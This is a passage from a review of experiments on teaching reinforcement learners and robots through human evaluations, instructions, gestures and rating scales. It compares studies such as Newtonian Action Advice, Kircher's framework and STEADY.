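A longer action gives the teacher more time to respond to it. Knox and colleagues' robot Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, so they made turns last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds. They also widened the range of assumed delays to between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. When several actions had the same predicted reward, Nexi repeated its previous one. It therefore changed actions less often, which left fewer moments when a button press could apply to two different actions.

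Repeating each action makes late evaluations less harmful, for the same reason that late instructions do less harm in Mountain Car. If the car kept each action for four steps, about three in four evaluations that arrived one step late would still apply to the action the teacher meant. But the car would also take up to two seconds to correct a mistake, and a delay that long could be dangerous for a robot near a staircase.

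Peng and colleagues slowed the learner only when it was unsure. People used rewards and punishments to teach a virtual dog tasks such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. The time per step, in seconds, was

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

H is the dog's uncertainty about the best action, calculated with natural logarithms. If the dog is sure, H is 0 and a step takes 0.51 seconds. If it is evenly split between two actions, H is 0.69 and a step takes 1.8 seconds.

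With 60 participants, training the dog at the variable speed took clearly less time than at a constant 2 seconds per step, and about as many actions. Compared with a constant 0.5 seconds, it took clearly fewer actions and about as much time. People also responded to a larger share of the slow steps, and one said "I feel less stressful when the dog slows down". Even so, 73% of those who had a preference chose a constant speed, mostly because the dog was easier to predict or control. Peng and colleagues measured how often people responded and how often the dog learned the task, but not whether each press reached the right step, so their study supports the delay explanation only indirectly.

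### Letting the teacher go back

Timing also causes problems for instructors, who may see a mistake coming too late to prevent it. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa built a version of Frogger in which the teacher can pause the game, go back up to 50 states and take over from there with the arrow keys. Going back also restores the learner's stored values from that point, erasing what it had learned since.

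Forty-nine college students taught for up to ten minutes each, and the learners then continued alone. These learners ended with an average reward of 40.96 per attempt, compared with 26.38 for learners that never had a teacher. When programs that could already play the game did the teaching instead, the learners did about as well, with averages between 41.78 and 44.80. Every student could rewind, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewinding and how much from the advice.

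Rewinding also didn't remove delay completely. Once the student took over, the game kept running, and the program treated every moment without a key press as an instruction to do nothing. If the student paused to think, the frog learned to stay still in traffic. The program could have avoided this by pausing the game until the student pressed a key.

If a robot rolls down the stairs, a teacher can rewind a recording of it and pause on the exact action to evaluate. Recordings suit evaluation well because evaluation concerns past actions anyway. An instruction given on a recording can still teach the robot what it should have done, but it comes too late to prevent the fall.

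## Spoken criticism and spoken instructions in a rescue game

The Mountain Car program carried out each instruction once and then discarded it. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) built a learner that follows an instruction for several steps and keeps it in memory afterwards. People taught this learner by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and taught a second learner by praising or criticising its actions.

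Both learners played Radiation World, a Minecraft-style game on a small grid of walls and open floor. The learner has to find an injured person and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. The map never changes and the teacher can see all of it, so the teacher usually knows the best route, which favours instruction. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also caution that the game is a simplistic toy problem.

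### How an instruction keeps going

The algorithm's name refers to Newton's first law, that a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. An instruction works like a push, and a setting called friction determines how soon the push wears off:

1. The teacher says "right". The program stores "right" for the learner's current tile, replacing any older instruction there, and the learner moves right.
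2. The learner keeps moving right for a set number of steps, S, unless the teacher says something else. The program also stores "right" for each tile along the way that has no instruction yet.
3. After S steps, the learner follows the stored instruction on any tile that has one. On other tiles it uses Bayesian Q-learning, which learns from the game's own reward.

The designer chooses S by multiplying the time an instruction should last by the number of steps the learner takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds. For a robot that takes two steps a second, an instruction lasting 2.5 seconds gives S = 5.

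The published algorithm has a flaw in its second step. Suppose a tile already has "left" stored, and the teacher says "right" on the tile just before it. The learner crosses both tiles to the right, but the program keeps the old "left" for the second one. On the next attempt, the learner goes right from the first tile and left from the second, so it shuttles between them until the teacher steps in. Replacing the old instruction on every tile the learner crosses would prevent this.

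### Turning instructions into criticism

Krening and Feigh first tested the learner with simulated teachers. The shortest route takes five steps down and five to the right. With S = 5, the instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the learner to take this route on every attempt, including the first, and earn a reward of 102.

That route passes next to the radiation. A safer one needed four instructions, took 12 steps and earned a reward of 100. The learner kept to the safer route because it always follows stored instructions, even when another route would earn more. Krening and Feigh see this as an advantage, since a teacher may care about more than the designer's reward. However, the learner also keeps following a bad instruction until the teacher replaces it.

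The comparison of the two interfaces used a simulated teacher with a list of one instruction for every tile. The teacher criticised one learner's moves, saying "good" if a move matched the list and "bad" if it didn't. This learner used Advise, a policy shaping algorithm that treats each label as uncertain evidence. It learned more slowly with criticism on 98% of its steps than the other learner did with instructions on 20%.

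An instruction carries more information than an evaluation, although Krening and Feigh call the input in this test equivalent. For an untrained learner with four moves, one of them right, an instruction carries 2 bits and an evaluation carries 0.81. But criticism on 98% of steps provides about 0.8 bits per step at the start, twice as much as instructions on 20% of steps, so the amount of information can't explain why the criticised learner was slower. The list may be part of the cause, because if "down" and "right" are equally good on some tile, the teacher calls one of them "bad".

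### What happened with human teachers

In the main experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 62 taught both learners. Half started with one learner and half with the other. They could stop when the learner did what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue. None were experts in machine learning. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran among the participants.

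People could praise or criticise in their own words, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time". Software turned their speech into text, and a second program, trained on film reviews, sorted the comments into positive and negative.

| | Instruction compared with criticism | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Higher | 0.0000003 |
| Training time | Shorter | 0.0008 |
| Steps per attempt | Fewer | 0.004 |
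| Number of inputs | No clear difference | 0.26 |
| Frustration | Lower | 0.005 |
| Perceived intelligence | Higher | 0.0001 |
| Clarity of how the learner used input | Higher | 0.00001 |
| Perceived speed of response | Higher | 0.000002 |
| Perceived performance | Higher | 0.035 |

The last five rows are people's own ratings on scales from 0 to 10. After a standard correction for running nine tests, every difference except the one in perceived performance remains significant. The p-values don't show how large the differences were, and the paper gives the averages only in charts. People spent less than about four minutes on each learner on average, judging by the charts' scales.

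Krening and Feigh conclude from the similar number of inputs that both learners took equal effort to teach. That goes too far, because a study of 24 people can miss a moderate difference, and a count of inputs doesn't measure how hard people had to think about each one.

Feigh and Krening's slides on the study, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, report why participants were frustrated. One "felt powerless to direct future actions" with the learner trained by criticism, especially when it was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another did not understand how the learner would use the criticism. No participant cited training time or reward as a reason for frustration.

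### Instruction, persistence and memory

The instructed learner had an extra advantage, because one instruction could last for several steps. The ten-step route shows how much this can save. Suppose that exactly one of the four moves is right on each tile, that the learner never forgets, and that someone puts it back after each wrong move. Learning by elimination then takes 2.25 evaluations per tile on average. If a learner can also carry on in the same direction for five steps once it knows the right move, the whole route takes this many inputs:

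| | Each input covers one step | Each right move continues for five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 22.5 | 4.5 |

Naming the move reduces the input by a factor of 2.25, and persistence reduces it by a factor of five with either interface. Krening and Feigh gave persistence only to the instructed learner, so the advantage of instruction in their comparison includes both reductions.

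The instructed learner repeats the ten-tile route every time after hearing it once. The learner using Advise also has a memory, but the label counts it keeps only change how likely it is to repeat a move. If the program assumes that 80% of labels are correct, one "good" gives a move a 57% chance of being repeated. Leaving aside what the learner has learned from the game's reward, one "good" on each tile gives it about a 0.4% chance of repeating the whole route, and three on each tile give it a 63% chance.

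In a second study that Feigh and Krening describe, another test with 24 people helps to separate these effects. Everyone taught four learners by voice, often for about four minutes each, and all four took instructions:

- one followed each instruction for five steps
- one followed it for a single step
- one followed it only some of the time
- one waited two seconds before following it

People found the five-step learner the least frustrating and the delayed learner the most frustrating. The five-step learner also earned more reward, in less time and with less input, than both the delayed learner and the one that sometimes ignored instructions. Feigh and Krening don't report the same advantage over the single-step learner, so persistence made teaching less frustrating but may not have improved the result.

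In simulation, when the teacher gave instructions on 20% of steps, the five-step learner did better than the single-step learner at first but worse later, because it kept following stored instructions that sent it into walls. A person would probably notice this and correct it, but the simulated teacher spoke at random.

Feigh and Krening liken the learner that sometimes ignored instructions to policy shaping. That learner's poor results suggest that people were frustrated with the criticised learner partly because it responded unreliably. A designer could change this without adding an action menu, by making the program always repeat a praised move, never repeat a rejected one, and keep going in the same direction after a "good". Testing that learner would give a much better estimate of what instruction itself adds.

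A designer could also keep the same program and change only the input. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) used a form of policy shaping that takes advice in ordinary language instead of "good" and "bad" labels, though an artificial agent gave the advice. Trying this with human teachers would show whether instructions still help when the learner treats them as uncertain evidence.

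Changing how the program uses criticism would not prevent a first jump into the radioactive pit, because the criticism would still come after the jump.

### When the teacher can't see the whole scene

In Radiation World, teachers could plan the whole route in advance. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues prevented this in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*. Their teachers used arrow keys instead of speech to guide a learner through a Minecraft maze to find another character. The teachers could see what the learner saw, along with a view from above that hid part of the maze. In one experiment, 24 people taught in a maze without hazards. In another, 30 people taught in a maze where falling into water ended the attempt and reduced the reward.

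Participants gave only instructions, so these experiments can't show whether instruction still beats criticism when the view is limited. They compared the same four kinds of learner as Feigh and Krening's second study, with small changes. For example, the delayed learner now followed an instruction for one step, and the unreliable one obeyed 60% of the time.

The earlier ranking held only partly:

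- The unreliable learner, not the delayed one, now frustrated people the most. It also earned the least reward.
- The five-step learner still got the best ratings for how clearly it used instructions, but people now rated the single-step learner as more intelligent.
- The delayed learner improved the most. In the maze with water it caused the least frustration, and people rated it as intelligent as the single-step learner.

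Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a short delay gives teachers time to decide what to do next, which would matter more when they can't see the route. But the delayed learner did only about as well as the single-step one in the maze without water, and it did worse in the maze with water.

The single-step learner earned the most reward in both mazes and in the earlier study with a full view. This is further evidence that persistence doesn't explain the higher reward from instruction. In the mazes, however, the five-step learner used Newtonian Action Advice while the other three used a different algorithm based on a neural network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

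In the maze without water, people also gave fewer instructions to the learners they taught later, perhaps because they were tired or had lost interest. The exception was the unreliable learner, which kept people busy only by frustrating them.

### Teaching a robot what an instruction means

Krening and Feigh's instructed learner recognised only four words, so it could not have followed an instruction such as "go round the pit". The criticised learner could accept phrases its designers had never thought of, because the program only needed to classify them as positive or negative. Instruction requires the teacher and the robot to share a signal for every action.

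The usual solution is for a designer to program the signals in advance. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, had the robot work out their meaning from evaluations. Suppose a teacher raises a fist to tell the cleaning robot to roll east. The robot can recognise the fist and knows that it is an instruction, but doesn't know which move it stands for. It rolls north, and the teacher responds with "bad". The program then makes two changes:

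p(tile, north) ← p(tile, north) − β

p(fist, north) ← p(fist, north) − β

Here p is the program's preference for a move and β is the learning rate. A "good" adds β to both preferences instead. Once the robot has rolled east and heard "good" a few times, it has learned to associate that move with both the tile and the fist. If the teacher then raises a fist when the robot is on a tile where it has never been evaluated, the robot can roll east straight away.

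The program also stores the gesture it has seen most often on each tile, so the teacher doesn't need to repeat it. To choose a move, it rates the moves once by tile and once by gesture, then takes the top move from whichever set of ratings has the larger gap between best and second best.

This saves work when the same action is right in many states. A robot with 100 tiles and eight moves has 800 pairings of tile and move to learn. With eight gestures, it has 64 pairings of gesture and move to learn, plus one gesture to remember for each tile, for a total of 164 things to learn.

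Najar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a maze and on a task where a robot sorts plain objects from patterned ones. They also tried the sorting task on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Najar taught it himself, evaluating its actions by nodding or shaking his head and instructing it with hand gestures. The table counts every evaluation and hand gesture. The simulation figures are the highest in 1,000 lessons with a perfect teacher, and the Baxter figures are averages of four lessons.

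| | Evaluations only | Evaluations and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, simulated | 563 | 159 |
| Maze, simulated | 568 | 227 |
| Sorting on Baxter, 72 states | 235 | 164 |
| Sorting on Baxter, 864 states | 466 | 215 |

The version with 864 states also recorded each object's colour and size, which didn't affect where the object belonged. With evaluations alone, the robot had to relearn the same moves for objects that differed only in colour or size, and it hadn't fully learned the task after an hour. With gestures, it learned the task in at most 24 minutes.

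These savings depended partly on a screen on Baxter's head that showed which gesture the program had stored for the current state. Najar gestured only when the stored gesture was missing or wrong. Without the screen, a teacher would probably repeat many gestures unnecessarily. The teacher can also use only gestures the robot can already detect, though nobody has to program what they mean.

The method tolerates some wrong gestures. In simulated sorting, nearly all lessons succeeded within 503 steps without gestures, within 103 with perfect gestures, and within 329 when one gesture in ten was wrong. When half were wrong, the figure rose to 1,011 steps, so the gestures slowed learning. Wrong evaluations are a bigger problem because the robot uses evaluations to learn what the gestures mean. When half the evaluations were wrong, the robot almost never learned either task, even with perfect gestures.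 The evaluators in the Mountain Car experiment were right only 48% of the time, so they could not have taught a robot this way.

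## Judging and instructing compared within one learning framework

The experiments by Krening and Feigh and by Bignold and colleagues changed both the interface and how the program used each press. To isolate the effect of the buttons, an experiment has to keep the learning method as similar as possible across interfaces.

A robot can't learn from "east" and "good" in exactly the same way, because they are different kinds of data. Researchers have dealt with this by converting instructions into rewards, training the same kind of model on each type of button press, or adding both types to one table.

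### Turning an instruction into a reward

Raza and Williams (2020), in *Human Feedback as Action Assignment in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had people teach a learner in a two-dimensional maze game on the web. With one method, the teacher rewarded the learner's actions. With the other, the teacher named an action, and the program worked out the reward by checking whether the learner took it. With rewards of +1 and −1, for example, the rule would be

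h = +1 if a = a*, and −1 otherwise

where a is the action the learner took and a* is the one the teacher named. In Raza's thesis, *Computational reinforcement learning using rewards from human feedback*, the learner acts on its own policy under this rule, so naming an action doesn't prevent a mistake.

The rule also discards most of the information in an instruction. If an untrained robot with eight moves rolls north when the teacher has named east, the program lowers the value of north but doesn't raise the value of east. The rule keeps only 0.54 bits of the instruction's 3, as much as an accurate evaluation would provide. If the program uses each named action only once, any improvement in learning has to come from the teacher, who might press more accurately, more often or at better moments.

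People taught the right behaviour significantly better by naming actions than by judging them. One possible reason is that the program gives the praise, so the teacher can't be too generous or judge the learner against its own past performance. But if two actions are equally good, the program punishes the one the teacher didn't name.

In a survey, people found both methods highly natural and usable, but assigning rewards took more mental effort. Assigning rewards repeatedly frustrated them, as did watching the learner disobey, and many wanted to control it directly. A program that carried out the named action and then rewarded it, as SPARC does, would prevent the disobedience.

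### Rating a learner or steering it

*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) reports a pilot study comparing evaluation with demonstration. Sixteen undergraduates taught Mountain Car and Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. With one method, the students pressed keys to reward or punish a TAMER learner. With the other, they steered using a key for each action, and the program learned to imitate them. This is close to an action menu, except that the student was in control the whole time. Both learners generalised in the same way, from the most similar situations in the teaching session.

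Steering gave better results in both games, during teaching and afterwards. But the two methods performed almost equally well when students used them second, after teaching the same game with the other method. The order effect is uncertain because a simulated coin toss put rating first for 14 of 16 students in Cart Pole and 9 of 13 in Mountain Car. The group was also small, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

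They tentatively concluded that people need more preparation to rate a learner than to steer it, and that raters should first play the game themselves or watch someone play it well. This weakens the argument that an evaluator needs less knowledge than an instructor.

Rating did have one advantage. The programs that students rated did at least as well on their own as they had during teaching. The programs that imitated students' steering did no better than the students had, and clearly worse in Mountain Car. Students who steered never saw what the program had learned, so they couldn't correct its weak points. SPARC avoids this problem because the robot shows its own policy during teaching.

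### Kircher's framework

In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Kircher (2019) built a program with up to three models: one for the game's own reward, one for the teacher's evaluations and one for the teacher's instructions. Each model assigns a value to every action in the current state. The program can use one model alone or combine several, for example by adding their weighted values and taking the action with the highest total.

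The evaluation model is TAMER, so pressing "bad" when the robot rolls north changes only the value of north. If the teacher instead presses "east", the instruction model moves the value of east towards 1 and the values of the other moves towards 0. An instruction therefore weakens the effect of any earlier mistaken instruction for the same state.

Kircher first tested the models with simulated teachers, which pressed at random on half the steps in two grid worlds and on 5% of the steps in Mountain Car. The two interfaces did about equally well:

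- In a grid with three goals worth different amounts, the evaluated learner reached a goal in every test, and the instructed one failed in 0.4% of tests.
- In a grid where the learner had to collect three passengers and avoid fires, the instructed learner always succeeded and the evaluated one usually did.
- In Mountain Car, both learners took about 135 steps to reach the top.

Whether the program remembered an instruction mattered more. A learner that followed each instruction once without storing it failed to reach any goal in 8.8% of tests in the first grid, compared with 3% for a learner without a teacher. In Mountain Car, it did not benefit substantially. Bignold and colleagues' program also followed each instruction once without storing it, although their teachers pressed far more often than 5% of the time.

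### Kircher's human teachers

The table shows how often the learners succeeded on their own after training. Where two people took part, it gives a figure for each.

| | Teachers | Training with each interface | Success after evaluations | Success after instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, first study | 5 people | 3 runs of 7 attempts each | 18.4% | 90.2% |
| Mountain Car, second study | 5 other people | 3 runs of up to 7 attempts each | 72% | 75% |
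| Lunar Lander, presses only | Kircher | 5 runs of 30 attempts | 0% | 83.6% |
| Lunar Lander, presses and game reward | Kircher | 5 runs of 50 attempts | 7.2% | 48.4% |
| The same, first try | 2 novices | 1 run of 50 attempts each | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| The same, a week later | The same 2 novices | 1 run of 50 attempts each | 0%, 1% | 0%, 44% |

In the first Mountain Car study, people gave input about equally often with both interfaces, but instruction gave much better results. The car took a step every 0.068 seconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single step, so TAMER spread each evaluation over about ten steps. The car trained by evaluation also tended to get stuck accelerating in one direction. If the teacher's "bad" presses lower the value of accelerating right below that of accelerating left, the car stops accelerating right and the teacher can no longer praise it for doing so,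 whereas an instructor can still press "right".

The robot also collected more reward during training when people instructed it (p = 0.0008). But the test treats 15 pairs of runs as independent, though they came from only five people. With one average per person, the same test couldn't give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five did better with instructions.

For the second study, Kircher changed how the program represented states and actions, to make learning more robust to wrong presses. The gap between the interfaces shrank from 72 percentage points to 3. The participants were new and had longer breaks between attempts, so the new representation may not explain the whole reduction. Even so, a comparison that uses the same learning method for both interfaces is still unfair if the method's settings suit one of them better.

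People could now also end a run early, and did so in five runs with evaluations and two with instructions. They gave clearly fewer evaluations towards the end of a run, but not clearly fewer instructions. Kircher suggests that evaluators have to watch what the car is doing, while instructors can keep pressing the right direction without noticing that the car no longer needs help. Two people preferred evaluating, two preferred instructing and one had no preference. One found evaluation easier because the screen showed which way the car was accelerating. Another found it harder because they had to watch both that display and the car.

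### An expert and two beginners land a spacecraft

In Lunar Lander, the learner has four actions and must bring a spacecraft down gently. Kircher acted as the expert teacher after many practice runs. With instructions alone, the learner landed safely in 83.6% of tests, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary learner after 200 attempts without a teacher. With evaluations alone, it never landed safely and again stopped using some actions, even though Kircher had made it act at random some of the time to prevent this.

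Adding the game's reward seems to have made the instructed learner worse, but the figures in the table aren't directly comparable. For these tests, Kircher switched off the model of the teacher's presses and used only the one trained on the game's reward.

The two novices, both in their fifties, had almost no success at first with either interface. A week later, one of them reached 44% with instructions, close to Kircher's own 48.4% under the same conditions. Neither got above 1% with evaluations. These results fit the view that instruction works well only once the teacher knows how to do the task, but two people are far too few to establish it.

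### Removing the delay

Kircher's last study used the grid with passengers and fires. An arrow showed the learner's next planned move, and each step lasted 1.2 seconds in the first round and 0.8 seconds in the second. Evaluators judged the planned move, so they had much less trouble matching a press to an action. Five people taught for up to 12 attempts per run and could press at most 20 times per attempt.

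With evaluations at the slower speed, an average of 1.8 of the 12 attempts succeeded. With instructions, people were satisfied after an average of 7.6 attempts, of which 7.2 had succeeded. All five people found instructing easier. Results were similar at the faster speed, with 1.2 successes from evaluations and 8 from instructions.

Late presses are therefore unlikely to be the only reason evaluation does worse. The limit on presses probably had a large effect. If an untrained learner has four possible moves and only one is right, 20 evaluations provide about 16 bits of information, while 20 instructions provide 40. The program also carried out each instruction immediately, which gave the instructors extra control.

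Kircher's conclusion that advice "basically always worked best" is too strong for the second Mountain Car study, where the two interfaces performed almost equally well.

### One table for both kinds of press

Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, tested the idea on a real robot arm with 20 people, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot. The arm had to mix a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar to a bowl but leaving out chocolate. It showed each planned action on a touchscreen before carrying it out.

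In suggestion mode, people could reject the planned action or pick another from a menu. In rating mode, they could reject the planned action and then rate whatever the robot did as good or bad. The program kept one advice table for both modes. A suggestion or a "good" added 1 to an action's entry, and a rejection or a "bad" subtracted 1. The robot planned the action with the highest entry and used Q-learning to settle ties.

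Everyone taught for ten attempts in each mode, in random order. The table leaves out one person in suggestion mode and two in rating mode whose robots never reached 80% of the maximum reward.

| | Suggestion mode | Rating mode | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median attempts to reach 80% of the maximum reward | 5 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Median total time | 17 minutes | 28 minutes | – |
| People who could communicate best in this mode | 18 | 2 or fewer | – |

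The small difference in attempts could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but all 20 people took longer in rating mode. The way they used the reject button helps explain both results. Most people in rating mode rejected plans until the robot proposed the action they wanted, then rated it "good". After that rating, the action has the highest entry in the table, just as it would after a suggestion. Rejections take time but don't count as attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't reflect the time spent on them.

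A button that cancels planned actions can therefore replace a menu, but teaching takes longer. Part of the extra time could come from the screen's timers, because rating mode allowed five seconds for a rejection and another ten for a rating, while suggestion mode had a single ten-second window. Both modes also allowed rejections, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with ratings alone.

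Ratings also caused more misunderstandings. One person rejected wrong plans until the right one came up, then rated it "bad" because the robot hadn't proposed it first. The right action and a rejected one then both scored −1, so the program couldn't distinguish them. Others used "bad" to criticise how the robot gripped an object, but the program applied the rating to the choice of action.

### When the teacher doesn't know the answer

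In their second task, Koert and colleagues tested what happens when people give unreliable advice. The same 20 people taught the robot to sort objects into two boxes. The right box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could measure but people couldn't see. People could see only the object's color, orange or blue, which had nothing to do with the right box.

To cope with wrong advice, the program followed its advice table with probability 1 − β and its own Q-learning with probability β. For the first several attempts β was 0, then it rose by 0.2 per attempt until it reached 1. If someone suggested an action that contradicted the robot's own experience, the robot also objected with probability β and proposed an alternative, but the person made the final choice. Koert and colleagues call β the robot's self-confidence, though it rose on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the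 robot had learned.

The robot learned a correct policy within 20 attempts for all 20 people in both modes. The median was 12 attempts in suggestion mode and 11 in rating mode, compared with 16.5 without a teacher. People were still useful because they knew the general procedure, such as picking up an object before taking it to a box. Rating mode again took much longer than suggestion mode, at 22 minutes compared with 13.

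The researchers had first simulated this task with a teacher who chose boxes at random. The rising β made up for the random choices, but that teacher accepted every objection, while only eight of the 20 real people did. Six refused more than 60% of the robot's proposals, and one of them refused them all. One participant wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me", and others wanted the robot to give reasons. Refusals are a particular problem for action menus, because a mistaken teacher can keep sending objects to the wrong box after the robot has learned the right one.

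### What simulated teachers leave out

A simulated teacher lets researchers repeat an experiment many times and change one thing at a time, which makes it useful for testing what a program does with presses of known quality. It is much less useful for predicting which interface people will teach better with. In Kircher's first human study of Mountain Car, the program used the same representation of states that had worked equally well for both interfaces in simulation. But the evaluated car got stuck on one direction, a problem that had never come up in simulation. Kircher suggests that the simulated teachers avoided it because they never changed how they gave feedback.

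People also differ in how often they press. In Kircher's second study, one participant pressed far more often than another. A low learning rate suits the frequent presser because it keeps new presses from erasing what the learner already knows, but it makes the learner respond too slowly to someone who presses rarely. This conflict doesn't appear in tests with a simulated teacher that presses on a fixed share of steps. Such a teacher also can't become frustrated, as Krening and Feigh point out, or misunderstand what a button is for.

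Simulations can also underestimate people. In the cocktail task, correct simulated suggestions made learning up to 10 times faster, and real people made it about 20 times faster. The two figures may not be directly comparable, and the simulation tested suggestions and rejections separately, but people could combine them. The volunteers who labelled Pac-Man games also did better than a simulated teacher.

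Kircher didn't build a simulated teacher for Lunar Lander because it wasn't clear what a plausible person would do. Fitting the simulated teacher to recorded button presses, as Knox and Stone did, could avoid this problem, though people might press differently when teaching another kind of learner.

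## Ratings finer than good or bad

In most of the experiments so far, people taught better with instructions than with evaluations. One possible reason is that two buttons are too few to express an opinion. Another is that an evaluator can only judge the action the robot took and can't name the right one. A finer scale would address only the first, and the kitchen experiment suggests that isn't enough, because people there had a reward slider and most still failed.

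### What a ten-point scale adds

Suppose the cleaning robot tries three of its eight moves on the first tile, where east is the right one. One teacher has two buttons and another rates from 1 to 10:

| Move | Two buttons | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| South-west | "Bad" | 2 |
| North | "Bad" | 5 |
| North-east | "Good" | 8 |
| East | Not tried | Not tried |

The ratings let the program rank all three moves, and they suggest that 8 may not be the best possible score. But the program has no rating for east, and if it picks the highest-rated move, the robot keeps rolling north-east until a random action takes it east.

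A program can sometimes work out from one action's rating how good the others are. Suppose there are eight directions and the teacher rates strictly by angle, with 10 for the right direction, 8 for its two neighbours, then 5, 2 and finally 1 for the opposite direction. If the program knows this, a 5 for north tells it that the right move is east or west. With this knowledge, it makes an average of 1.25 wrong moves before finding the right one, compared with 3.5 when it learns from "good" and "bad" by elimination. This requires a very consistent teacher and actions that resemble each other in a known way, so it wouldn't work for picking up the spoon and picking up the flour, where a rating for one gives no hint about the other.

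### How steadily people use the scale

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how consistently people rate a robot's movements. The researchers recruited 90 people online to watch a robot arm move towards a button and press it. Each three-second clip showed one movement. Half the participants rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Each participant watched 200 clips without being told that the second hundred were the same as the first.

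| | Same answer to the same clip |
|---|---|
| "Good"/"bad" | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

If each person had a fixed opinion of every clip and sometimes pressed the wrong button at random, 76.3% agreement would mean that about 14% of presses were mistakes, which is a lot for such a simple task.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the scale is about as consistent as two buttons if small mismatches are ignored. But allowing a difference of two points in either direction means that up to five of the eleven possible ratings count as a match, which gives up much of the extra detail. Still, someone answering at random would match within two points only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for two buttons. The scale probably carries somewhat more information than two buttons, but much less than eleven levels could.

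People's standards also shifted. The average rating changed noticeably in the second half for 41 of the 45 people using the scale and 33 of the 45 using two buttons, more often upwards than downwards. Sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with two buttons, a difference of only about 0.17 seconds per clip.

### Turning ratings back into "good" and "bad"

A 6 may be praise from one teacher and criticism from another. To deal with this, Yu and colleagues developed STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), which sorts each teacher's ratings into a positive and a negative group:

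1. The program splits the first 20 ratings at their average.
2. It puts each new rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative one into the positive group, unless the new rating is itself one of these.
4. It passes on a "good" or "bad" label with a weight, which is larger for ratings further from the opposite group.

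Suppose a generous teacher has given ratings of 8, 9 and 9, which are in the positive group, and 5 and 6, which are in the negative group. The next rating is another 6. The two groups' averages would be 2.5 points apart if it joined the positive group and 3 points apart if it joined the negative group. The program chooses the wider gap, so it treats the 6 as "bad", although 6 is above the middle of the scale.

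The researchers then trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's ratings and ran each learner ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. The table compares these learners' average scores with those of learners trained on "good" and "bad" ratings.

| How the program used the 0-to-10 ratings | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| STEADY | +4.22 |
| Above 5 is "good", the rest "bad" | −0.77 |
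| Rating minus 5, used directly | −0.90 |
| Above the average of recent ratings is "good", the rest "bad" | −1.85 |

The scale was therefore useful only with the right processing. Part of STEADY's gain may also come from adapting to each teacher. A program could do this with two buttons as well, for example by giving more weight to the button a teacher presses less often, but the experiment didn't include such a learner.

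The finer scale did not help with untried actions either. The robot had 3,500 possible state-action pairs, and each person saw at most 100 of them.

The best number of rating levels isn't clear. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had simulated teachers rate stretches of a robot's movement instead of single actions. More levels gave better results for a walking figure, but two or three worked better than a larger number for a four-legged robot, possibly because the researchers had spaced the levels badly.

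Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose the number of rating levels themselves. Their eight participants used between 4 and 12 levels and reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their program uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether a teacher thinks the step from 3 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 7. Given the same human ratings, the program learned faster and reached higher scores than the method by White and colleagues.

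### Rating progress instead of quality

A finer scale can also measure progress instead of quality. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the same group asked people how much of a task the robot had completed, from 0 to 100, and compared these answers with ordinary quality ratings on the same scale. Nobody used "good" and "bad" buttons, so any conclusion about what those buttons would have missed is inferred from the quality ratings.

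The researchers ran two online studies with 76 people in total. In the first, 40 people judged a robot reaching, pouring and spinning. The group that rated progress took 22 minutes and 3 seconds on average, and the group that rated quality took 23 minutes and 10 seconds. The groups did not differ clearly in time or on any part of a workload questionnaire.

In the second, 36 people watched a robot make tea in five ways. The table shows their average answers at the last step.

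| What the robot did | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup on the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Stirred without picking up the stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Forgot the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The difference is clearest in the last row, where the final movement looked fine, so people gave it a high quality rating even though the robot had no cup. A teacher with two buttons would probably have pressed "good". The second row shows the opposite case, a mistake that did no lasting harm. People giving progress ratings also agreed with each other more closely when the robot made mistakes, although the evidence for this was weak in two of the four cases.

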